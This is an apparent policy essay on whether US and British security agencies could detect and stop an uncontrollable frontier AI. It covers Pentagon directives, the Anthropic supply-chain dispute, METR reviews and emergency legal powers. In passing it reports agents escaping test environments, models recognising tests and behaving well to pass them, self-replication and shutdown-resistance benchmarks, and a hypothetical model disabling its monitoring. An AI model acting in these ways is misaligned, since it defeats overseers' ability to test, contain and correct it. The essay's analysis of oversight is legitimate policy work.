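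Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center until 2020, is more cautious about remedies. He wrote the survey's foreword with Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive. They call the results "not comforting" and point out that experts can't agree whether a loss of control would be visible before it mattered. They advise AI companies to invest in testing and evaluation instead of putting resources into the race for capability.

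But they do not ask anyone to stop. They recommend that the US government reorganise itself around "a new logic of competition", which assumes the competition will continue. Shanahan knows the Pentagon's AI work better than Mullen or Rice, so his reluctance to recommend a halt deserves at least as much weight as their signatures.

The subject has also become respectable among defence analysts. *Sovereign Agents*, a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington defence think tank, covers how control of AI could be irreversibly lost.

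Retired officers have opposed dangerous weapons before, with little effect. General Lee Butler commanded America's strategic nuclear forces until 1994. Two years later he called for the abolition of nuclear weapons, and dozens of other retired generals and admirals from several countries joined him, but the United States kept its arsenal. Butler seems to have sincerely changed his mind, but only after he had given up the authority to do much about it.

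Retired officials don't all have the same incentives. Paul Nakasone, a general who led the National Security Agency until February 2024, joined OpenAI's board that June. Former officials can have a financial or professional interest in AI development, or they can stand to build a reputation by opposing it.

### People still in office

Serving officials rarely speak about loss of control in public. The clearest exception is Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's MI5. In his annual threat speech in October 2025, a few days before the superintelligence statement came out, he said MI5 needed to look ahead to risks from "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control" (McCallum (2025), in *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025*).

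McCallum said he chose his words carefully. He was "not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios", called himself a tech optimist on the whole, and said MI5 already uses AI to search images and messages. But he thought it would be "reckless" to ignore AI's potential to cause harm, even if AI never meant to. He expected MI5, GCHQ and the AI Security Institute to be thinking about it already. The Independent took this to mean that British spies had begun work on the problem.

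The passage came near the end of a long speech about terrorism, Russia, Iran and China. It is still significant because a serving intelligence chief included AI that evades human control among the things his agency should prepare for, much as Tegmark imagines an American official doing. But preparing to defend the country from such systems is different from preventing companies from building them, and McCallum proposed no limit on development. Earlier in the speech, he said choices about China policy "are for government, informed by expert security advice". Decisions about superintelligence would likewise fall to government, with security agencies advising.

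Most public statements in Washington have instead played down the risk of losing control of AI. In September 2026, a senior Pentagon official pushed back against growing fears about AI, days after an Anthropic researcher's public warning, according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026). The Pentagon's AI strategy, published in January, puts speed ahead of perfect alignment.

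*Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026), a critical commentary in Truthdig, argues that an administration that treats technological primacy as a national security imperative can oppose any slowdown as strategically dangerous. On that view, resisting a pause protects the state, and an official who asks for one has to explain why it wouldn't help China.

These public remarks are an unreliable guide to what serving officials think in private. A colonel or a career analyst can't easily contradict the president's policy in an interview, and a political appointee who did so would probably soon lose their job. Respondents to the survey, which promised confidentiality, expressed their doubts more freely. The Institute for Security and Technology noticed that the support for regulation in its anonymous answers had not led to broad public calls for it. More people inside the government probably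 worry about losing control than its spokesmen suggest, but their worry won't stop development if they keep quiet.

In May 2025, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance, who sits on the National Security Council, whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on while America paused.

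## What have Western defence and intelligence agencies done so far?

Security agencies have had to decide what their weapons may do alone, which AI models to buy and on whose terms, and how to react when a new model turns out to be dangerous. These decisions are better evidence than survey answers because they cost money and commit people to a course of action. They show that armed forces are fairly careful to keep control of their weapons, but there is no public evidence that any agency has stopped a frontier AI project because it feared losing control of the result.

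### The American rule on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main safeguard is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and last revised in 2023. The directive requires human judgment over the use of force, and developers must show that a weapon is reliable under realistic conditions, according to a Pentagon summary. New weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves generally need approval from senior officials before development and again before troops receive them. The directive also applies the Pentagon's AI principles, one of which requires the ability to "disengage or deactivate" a system that behaves in unintended ways.

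A superintelligence that resisted shutdown would fail that test, but it would probably run in a data centre, where the Department of Defense's directive doesn't apply. The directive excludes autonomous "cyberspace capabilities" and any autonomous system that is not a weapon, so it doesn't cover an agent that breaks into foreign networks or a model that plans campaigns or designs its own successor.

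Even for weapons, the directive's wording is flexible. CNAS (2023) annotated the revised text and pointed out that the central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", had not changed. The appropriate level for a missile defence battery may be very low. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review when the military need is urgent, although the US Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* requires the defence secretary to report such waivers. Outsiders can't tell whether the directive has ever blocked a weapon, because the department has disclosed little about how it applies the policy, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

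In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* called for tighter definitions because people routinely confuse "semi-autonomous" weapons with ones that need no operator. The deadline was 3 September, and the department does not seem to have published a new version.

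Meanwhile, the Pentagon wants many more autonomous weapons. On 30 September the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command's organisers want it running by October 2027. If Congress does not pass the legislation they need, they wrote, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The plan is weak evidence about superintelligence because cheap drones are built for narrow tasks, but it suggests that the department worries more about having too little autonomy than too much.

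### Two presidential memoranda

In October 2024 President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25, which told agencies to adopt AI faster but also set up some checks on the most capable models. It instructed the US AI Safety Institute, a civilian body in the Commerce Department, to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The tests were to assess whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, carry out malicious acts autonomously, or automate the development of other dangerous models. The last two abilities would matter in a loss of control. A companion framework listed uses of AI that agencies could not pursue, such as removing people from decisions about nuclear weapons.

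None of this is still in force, because President Trump rescinded the memorandum and its "associated guidance" on 5 June 2026 by signing the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

NSPM-11 requires agencies to make sure that any AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary. A system that nobody could correct would break this rule, so on paper the United States has promised that its security agencies will not use one. The agencies must also prioritise research on controllability. The promise does not, however, cover AI that companies build for other customers.

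The same passage requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's approval. This makes sense in wartime, when a supplier could make its customer lose a battle by switching a system off remotely. But the company that trained a model usually understands its failures best. If a model in a classified network began to act on its own, the agency using it would have to notice and stop it without counting on the company's help.

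Commentators disagree about whether the memorandum favours speed or caution. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift in priority from governance to speed, and the privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) takes a similar view. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a more custodial government, partly because of the testing requirements and the power to drop uncooperative suppliers. The text better supports *Speed Over Caution*, because it directs agencies to make frontier models broadly available to their staff "without delay", and the power to drop suppliers protects the government from companies rather than from AI.

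### The risks of "imperfect alignment"

Hegseth had already set out the Pentagon's priorities in a six-page strategy on 9 January 2026. The Department of War (2026) wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Hegseth did not define alignment, and the sentence comes in a paragraph about adoption rates, so he may partly have meant agreement among offices. The more natural reading is that he meant the behaviour of AI systems, and The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reads it that way. The article also reports that the Navy has adopted the same trade-off in its own strategy.

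The accompanying orders favour speed. The department must deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and a "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in statute. Hegseth also wanted officials to clear obstacles in testing and certification, and to weigh risks "as if we were at war". The department's internal AI platform, GenAI.mil, grew from 80,000 daily users at its launch in December 2025 to 1.5 million by June, according to The Decoder.

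The Pentagon wanted to move faster on AI before this administration took office. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) counts the January document as the third such strategy in four years.

This evidence counts against Tegmark's argument, but it is less decisive than it looks. Hegseth was writing about chatbots, planning tools and agents whose mistakes people can usually undo. Someone could accept imperfect alignment in those systems and still reject it in a superintelligence. But his strategy doesn't specify a level of capability at which imperfect alignment would become unacceptable, and a department that installs every new model within a month could pass that level without anyone deciding to.

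The US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*, part of the annual defence act, required the defence secretary to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the committee is chaired by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, so it outranks most Pentagon committees. ARI, an advocacy group that lobbied for the provision, says the committee's tasks include estimating when AGI might arrive, tracking rivals' progress towards it, and working out how to adopt it with the risks in mind. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold expect the committee to also write policy on governing AGI and reducing its risks.

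The committee is due to report to Congress around the start of 2027. It has published nothing so far, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has set it up. A committee this senior could recommend a limit on what the department will use. But its remit includes adopting advanced AI, and it has no authority over what companies build.

### Britain's tests and principles

British officials have done more work on loss of control itself, mostly at the AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025), a civilian body that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. In April 2025 it published RepliBench, a set of tests that divide self-replication into steps, such as renting computing power, copying a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and surviving attempts to shut it down. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that December, the institute reported success rates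 of about 60% on its self-replication tests, up from 5% in 2023. The tasks were simplified and the setting was controlled, so the results don't show that a model could spread in the real world or would try to. The institute has also launched the Alignment Project, which began with £15 million to fund outside research.

This is serious work on recognising the danger, but the institute depends on companies for access and cannot forbid a release. If its staff found a model that could escape, they would have to persuade the company or a minister to act.

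Britain's Ministry of Defence has rules much like the Pentagon's. In 2022 it said it opposed weapons that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement", and in 2024 it issued JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI for its own systems. The government's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 urged a faster move to autonomy and AI, including a £1 billion "digital targeting web" to link sensors and weapons by 2027. GCHQ's public work on AI is mostly about protecting systems from hackers. The head of MI5 has named AI that evades human control as a risk to prepare for, but no British defence or intelligence agency appears to have published a policy on what to do about a company building it.

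### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the best-documented case of a security establishment acting against a frontier lab. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to put fewer limits on its AI.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's model, in 2024. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the company had Top Secret clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms allowed uses including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that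 Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that lawmakers had not written surveillance law with AI in mind.

At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security, which restricts defence business with it. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply the government. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats Anthropic as a danger and the other as indispensable. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

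At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments that relied on it up to six months. Hegseth then announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company, and he signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei about a revised contract and said "we are very close here".

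Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. It won in California on 27 August but lost 2–1 on 25 September in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law at issue | Section 3252, on sabotage by an "adversary" | A 2018 law on manipulation by "any person" |
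| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No | Yes, whatever its motives |
| Why did the department act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Was the lack of advance notice unlawful? | Yes | Any error was harmless |
| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion stands |

The two rulings can both stand because they apply different laws, and the appeals judges had "no quarrel" with how the California court applied the narrower one. But the courts contradict each other about the department's motive. The dissenting appeals judge, Karen Henderson, thought Congress did not mean the 2018 law to cover a contractor that openly enforces limits on its product. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

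On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November, with the petition still undecided, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

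### Control over the supplier

Hegseth used the threat of exclusion to remove limits that a supplier had put on its own product, including one that would have kept people in charge of killing. The company wanted a firmer guarantee of that control than its customer would accept.

The department has a respectable case. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a vendor who reserves control over lawful military uses makes operations uncertain. An elected government also has a better claim than a company to decide how its armed forces fight. Hegseth objected to Anthropic writing the rules, but he was not asking to build weapons without any, since Directive 3000.09 still applied.

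That objection shows that by control the department meant having a supplier it trusted. Michael's memo warned that the military would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party". His remedy was to change suppliers, which still left the military with a black box. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, and fell back on the argument that it could not trust the company.

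Two of the appeals judges did raise concerns about the technology itself. At the hearing in May, Gregory Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable", and Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Tegmark expects security officials to share this concern. But if it had been the department's real reason, the department would have had to exclude every frontier lab.

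Anthropic also had much less power over Claude than Michael implied. It could not see the military's prompts, or alter or shut down a model it had delivered. The appeals court answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the department cannot rely on systems "trapped in amber". On this reasoning, Anthropic was a risk because it trained the model, but training is also how developers align a model. A military that wants a frontier model free of its maker's influence would have to train and align one itself.

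The dispute does offer Tegmark some encouragement. Officials acted within days when they felt that a contract clause challenged their authority, so they would hardly accept a machine that ignored orders. They might move just as fast against a lab that was about to release an uncontrollable system. But the same measure would not be enough, because it cut the company off from customers without restricting its research. Anthropic announced a much more dangerous model on 7 April, five weeks after the designation.

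### Mythos and the escaped agents

The new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so good at finding software flaws that Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, so they could secure their systems. The company made that decision itself, after briefing senior officials.

American agencies wanted to use the model. By the second half of April, the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA were reportedly deploying it, and the White House budget office was preparing rules to let other agencies do the same. Amodei had "productive and constructive" talks with White House officials on 17 April, seven weeks after the president ordered the government to stop using his company's products. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model's hacking ability and published the results.

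According to Klare, the administration at first joined Anthropic in trying to restrict access to Mythos. Experts soon realised that other companies, including some in China, had similar abilities or would have them before long. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that lets the NSA decide which systems count as "covered frontier models" and sets up a government review of them before release. Developers submit their models voluntarily. The order also creates a clearinghouse for companies and agencies to find and fix software flaws together.

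These responses treat Mythos as a tool an enemy might use, which was the right worry about that model. They also let an intelligence agency see dangerous systems early, which is progress towards recognising a threat. But if an NSA tester found signs that a new model would resist shutdown, under this order the agency could only ask the company to wait.

In July and August 2026, developers disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and entered outside systems. The security agencies' public response was muted. The executive order and NSPM-11 both predated the disclosures, and in September a senior Pentagon official was still playing down fears about AI. The NSA and GCHQ may well have investigated in secret, as they would after any serious intrusion, but there is no public sign that either asked a lab to suspend its work. Agencies might react very differently to an escape that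 did lasting damage.

### Nuclear launch, and possible exceptions

Western governments have been firmest about keeping human control over nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision to use them. Britain and France made similar commitments that year, and in November 2024 Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress wrote the same policy into the defence act for 2025.

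These promises were easy to make, because no president wants to hand the decision to a machine. They are also easy to lose track of. Trump seems to have removed the ban on taking people out of nuclear decisions when he rescinded the 2024 memorandum and its associated guidance, and the public text of NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear weapons. But Congress's policy still stands, and a classified annex may cover the subject, so this does not show that the administration wants AI to launch missiles.

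No comparable commitment covers frontier AI projects. Mythos is the closest example of a government holding one back. If Klare is right, the administration supported limits on a frontier model because it was dangerous. But officials were worried about hackers using Mythos, not about the model acting by itself. The limits also applied to who could use Mythos and left Anthropic free to develop its next model.

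Other possible exceptions are weaker. American restrictions on chip exports slow Chinese AI projects, but their stated purpose is to keep a rival from gaining military advantages. In January 2025 the US Navy told its personnel not to use DeepSeek, a Chinese model, citing security and ethical concerns about its origin, but the order covered only them.

So far, agencies and the leaders they advise have chosen voluntary reviews for frontier models, although they have had several chances to prepare in other ways, such as making tests compulsory or giving a named official the authority to say no. Nobody has yet built a superintelligence, so no agency has passed up a chance to block one. An agency could also have stopped something in secret, perhaps by quietly warning a lab's chief executive, and the public might not find out for years.

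## Could they recognise the danger in time and stop a company?

To block an uncontrollable system, officials would have to learn about it early enough and have a legal way to stop the company from building it. They currently depend on the companies for most of their information, and American law gives them little power over a model that is still in training.

### What would a warning look like?

Anthropic's Mythos model changed minds in Washington in April 2026. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes senior officials dismissing national security risks from AI for months before the model was announced. The danger was easy to show to sceptics because Mythos found real flaws in software, but nobody can demonstrate loss of control in the same way without losing control of something.

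Officials would mostly have to rely on test results, and models often notice when they are being tested. Suppose, for illustration, that officials initially see a 20% chance that a model is uncontrollable. A controllable model passes their test 95% of the time, while an uncontrollable one passes 70% of the time because it usually recognises the test and behaves well. After a pass, the chance that the model is uncontrollable falls only to about 16%. After a failure it rises to 60%, which leaves a 40% chance that the company is right if it insists that nothing is wrong. Whatever the exact numbers, a pass is weak evidence that a model is controllable if a dangerous model would usually pass too.

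Real incidents are more persuasive than tests, though people interpret them differently too. One official could see the OpenAI agent's escape in July as a case of an AI that its makers failed to contain, while another could see it as an ordinary security lapse that did no lasting harm. Experts give officials little help in choosing between these interpretations, and the security professionals surveyed in 2026 were evenly split on whether there would be reliable warning signs.

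The danger could also grow gradually. AI took over about a quarter of Anthropic's research within five months, presumably because engineers made thousands of small choices to give the model tasks it did well enough. An official who wanted to object would have struggled to decide when to do so, because no single event marked the change.

### What METR saw and what it could publish

Companies set thresholds partly to create such a day. Anthropic's safety policy has one for AI that speeds up the company's own research. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it added that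 "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, the independent evaluator, calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

Outsiders know about this gap only because Anthropic let METR investigate. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small METR team spent 11 weeks on the question between August and October. The team saw performance data for unreleased models, computing and staffing figures, and employee surveys, and it interviewed about 15 people. It did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or to the unreleased models.

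Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information before METR published. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable aim, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would make the race worse. But the cuts leave a senator or a Pentagon analyst with conclusions they cannot check. METR could state its main conclusions freely and listed what it had to leave out, though it found some of the cuts hard to describe.

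Reading the full version wouldn't have settled the matter. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain. The headline estimate is that progress has roughly doubled in speed, but the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Lorica notes that it drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other labs' models.

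METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the evidence showed Anthropic had crossed it. Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

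METR published its verdict on the July models on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date it concerned. If Anthropic was moving at twice its old speed, it made about 32 weeks of progress at the old rate in that time. This was a good case, because the company cooperated and the reviewers were skilled. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the same subject, it found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence about risk because of its small sample and the way the questions were framed. An official without METR's expertise could easily have taken the survey at face value.

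Congress could compel companies to disclose more. Mowshowitz endorses a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that it subpoena Anthropic, which would let members read the missing evidence in private. They lack that evidence now. In September ARI (2026) and other groups, including Tegmark's institute, complained to Senate leaders that neither lawmakers nor the public have "any meaningful insight" into what unreleased models can do. But a subpoena works best when Congress knows what to ask for, and a company is unlikely to receive one if nobody outside has heard of its dangerous model.

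### The government's own testers

The American body that tests AI models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. No statute guarantees its existence. The Commerce Secretary set it up in its present form, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, so a later secretary could presumably close it. CAISI can test a model only if the developer agrees, and it cannot forbid a company to train or release one.

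It is also small. In 2024 Congress allowed the institute up to $10 million, less than the cost of a single large training run. A draft bill from June 2026 would authorise $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, according to the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Britain's AI Security Institute has had more resources, with more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year in 2025, but it has no more legal power over developers than CAISI.

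Testing needs enough funding even if Congress makes it compulsory. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a rule that no model may proceed until CAISI has tested it would work only if CAISI could keep up with every new model. If testers fall behind, they either approve models without testing them properly or delay safe ones until the companies complain to the White House. But there are only about five frontier labs, and the institute suggests that a government team might test their models faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors.

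The intelligence agencies have better-paid experts and more experience with secrets, and the NSA already takes part in the voluntary reviews. But the NSA's expertise is in breaking into and protecting computer systems, which is more useful for judging what a hacker could do with a model than what the model would do on its own.

### Planning for a loss of control

In written testimony in March 2025, Jim Mitre of RAND described an extreme case in which an AGI resists being turned off because it needs to keep running to achieve its objectives. In RAND's video of his advice, he said that the government should "have plans ready" in case control was lost or China unexpectedly got ahead. He also wanted the security community to understand the technology better and to look for ways that it could produce a decisive weapon. An agency could look for such weapons and still put off making contingency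 plans.

Four months later, the AI Action Plan did recommend that agencies prepare for AI incidents, but only for failures that interrupt critical services. RAND has run games in which current and former officials play the National Security Council during an AI crisis. Such games can reveal that none of the participants knows who is in charge, but they don't give anyone new authority. Neither the American nor the British government appears to have published a plan for what to do if a lab loses control of a model.

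The body closest to having this role is the Super Intelligence Force, which the White House unveiled in October 2026 under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). An intelligence chief now leads the government's work on superintelligence, whereas previously no one was clearly in charge of it. By early December the force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). No federal statute requires the companies to comply, though a request from that office is awkward to refuse.

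### Which laws could stop a training run?

A president who wanted to stop a lab tomorrow would ask White House lawyers what existing law allows, but Congress wrote all the relevant statutes for other purposes.

**The Defense Production Act**, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president put defence orders ahead of other customers, allocate materials and facilities for national defence, and demand information from industry. President Biden used the information power in a 2023 order that required reports on training runs of more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. A president can therefore use the act at least to find out about a model in training.

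Whether it can stop one is less clear. In 1951 the Truman administration used the act to halt the manufacture of colour television sets, and a president could try something similar by allocating a lab's computing power to defence work. But the aim in 1951 was to save scarce materials for the war, not to stop a dangerous technology. The act now limits such controls over civilian markets to materials that are scarce and essential to defence, so the government would have to persuade a judge that it needed the chips, when its real aim would be to stop the company from using them.

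**The International Emergency Economic Powers Act** lets the president block transactions after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes substantially from abroad. He could use it to cut a lab off from a foreign investor or customer. It is poorly suited to stopping an American company from training a model with American money in an American data centre, because that threat would be mainly domestic.

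**Export controls** cover goods, software and technology that leave the country, and the Commerce Department can impose them quickly by letter. In January 2025 the Biden administration applied them to the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration dropped that rule in May. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. Because frontier labs employ many foreign researchers, a broad order could badly disrupt a project, but it would not forbid the remaining Americans to finish the training run.

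**Invention secrecy orders** require inventors to keep an invention secret. The patent office can issue one if a defence agency decides that publishing a patent application would harm national security, and roughly 6,000 are in force. An AI lab can avoid them by not applying for a patent. The orders also restrict disclosing an invention, so they wouldn't stop a lab from building superintelligence.

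**Nuclear secrecy** goes much further. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about designing nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979 officials used the law to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but gave up after others published similar material. No such law covers AI. Congress could pass one, but secrecy would not make a superintelligence easier to control. The act's licensing rules are a more useful precedent. A company cannot run a nuclear reactor until it has satisfied a regulator, and for AI that power to refuse would matter far more than secrecy.

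If the president ordered a halt in the name of national security without authority from Congress, the order might not survive in court. When Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled against him 6–3 because Congress had not given him the power. A president who believed that a model was about to escape might still act first and argue about it afterwards, and the company might obey, but that would depend on the nerve of two or three people.

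### Three bills that would change this

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI. Hashim and colleagues describe a common structure in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee evaluations and the government could block dangerous models. The bills differ on when the government could block a model.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
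|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who would test? | Licensed private organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the labs |
| Who could block a model? | The Commerce Secretary, in the July version | The new regulator, by withholding approval | The Commerce Secretary |
| When? | During development, internal use or release, if catastrophe is imminent | Before release | Before release, or at once in an emergency |
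| Could it limit training in normal times? | No | Apparently not | Yes, by capping how fast capabilities grow |

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, which covers the July version of the FRONTIER Act, is the most detailed public account of an emergency power. The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That includes a material risk that a model evades its developer's control and contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in one incident. Defying an order could cost a company $10 million a day for each violation.

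The July bill would have made this the only way for any federal body to restrict a frontier model on those grounds. If a court read that literally, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies could not stop a dangerous project themselves and would have to convince the Commerce Secretary to act.

The MONITOR Act is a licensing scheme, and Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise the administration's current approach to releases. That suggests the voluntary reviews have become harder to refuse than the word "voluntary" implies. But a rule that applies at release has a serious weakness, because a superintelligence could escape from the company that built it before anyone applied to release it.

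Of the three proposals, the SAFE AI Act does the most about this, and it is the only one with a Republican backer. Evaluators would test models before a company used them, even internally. CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight" of research, and Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Rep. Sara Jacobs, one of the Act's sponsors, describes the emergency power as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

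The proposed law would allow emergency orders almost immediately, but most of its other provisions would take 18 months to come into force. Even if it passed in January 2027, the routine tests and limits would not start until mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher before then.

Other members of Congress have proposed narrower powers. A bipartisan bill that followed the OpenAI escape would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in some emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that Senate negotiators were also drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models. None of these is law, and any of them would need President Trump's signature or enough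 votes to override a veto. He still opposed regulation in mid-September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

### What could Britain do?

British ministers have no power designed for this either. The National Security and Investment Act lets them block the sale of a company or its technology, and they used it in 2022 to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese firm. A lab that develops its own model isn't buying or selling anything, so the act mostly doesn't cover it.

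The Civil Contingencies Act is a better fit. It lets the government make temporary regulations that prohibit activities or requisition property when an emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare or security has begun or is about to begin. In principle, the government could use them to shut down a training run in Britain within hours. The regulations lapse after 30 days, or sooner if Parliament does not approve them, and ministers would have to show that existing laws were not enough. The government chose not to use these powers even during the covid pandemic, so officials would have to improvise.

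Google DeepMind, Britain's best-known AI lab, is based in London but owned by an American company. The British government could order researchers in London to stop working on a model, but it couldn't shut down a data centre in Iowa. Unless the model was being trained in Britain, ministers could probably help most by showing the AI Security Institute's test results to the US government.

### A lab calls Washington

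Suppose that in January 2027 the head of safety at an American lab tells the chief executive that a half-trained model has repeatedly disabled its monitoring during tests, and that she doesn't know whether anyone could control the finished version. The chief executive decides to tell the government in confidence.

No federal law specifies whom to call. CAISI, the NSA and Clayton's task force are all plausible contacts, and whichever gets the call will probably tell the others. The National Security Adviser might know by Tuesday and the president by Wednesday. The NSA asks to test the model. Testing takes weeks, and the results may be as ambiguous as the lab's own.

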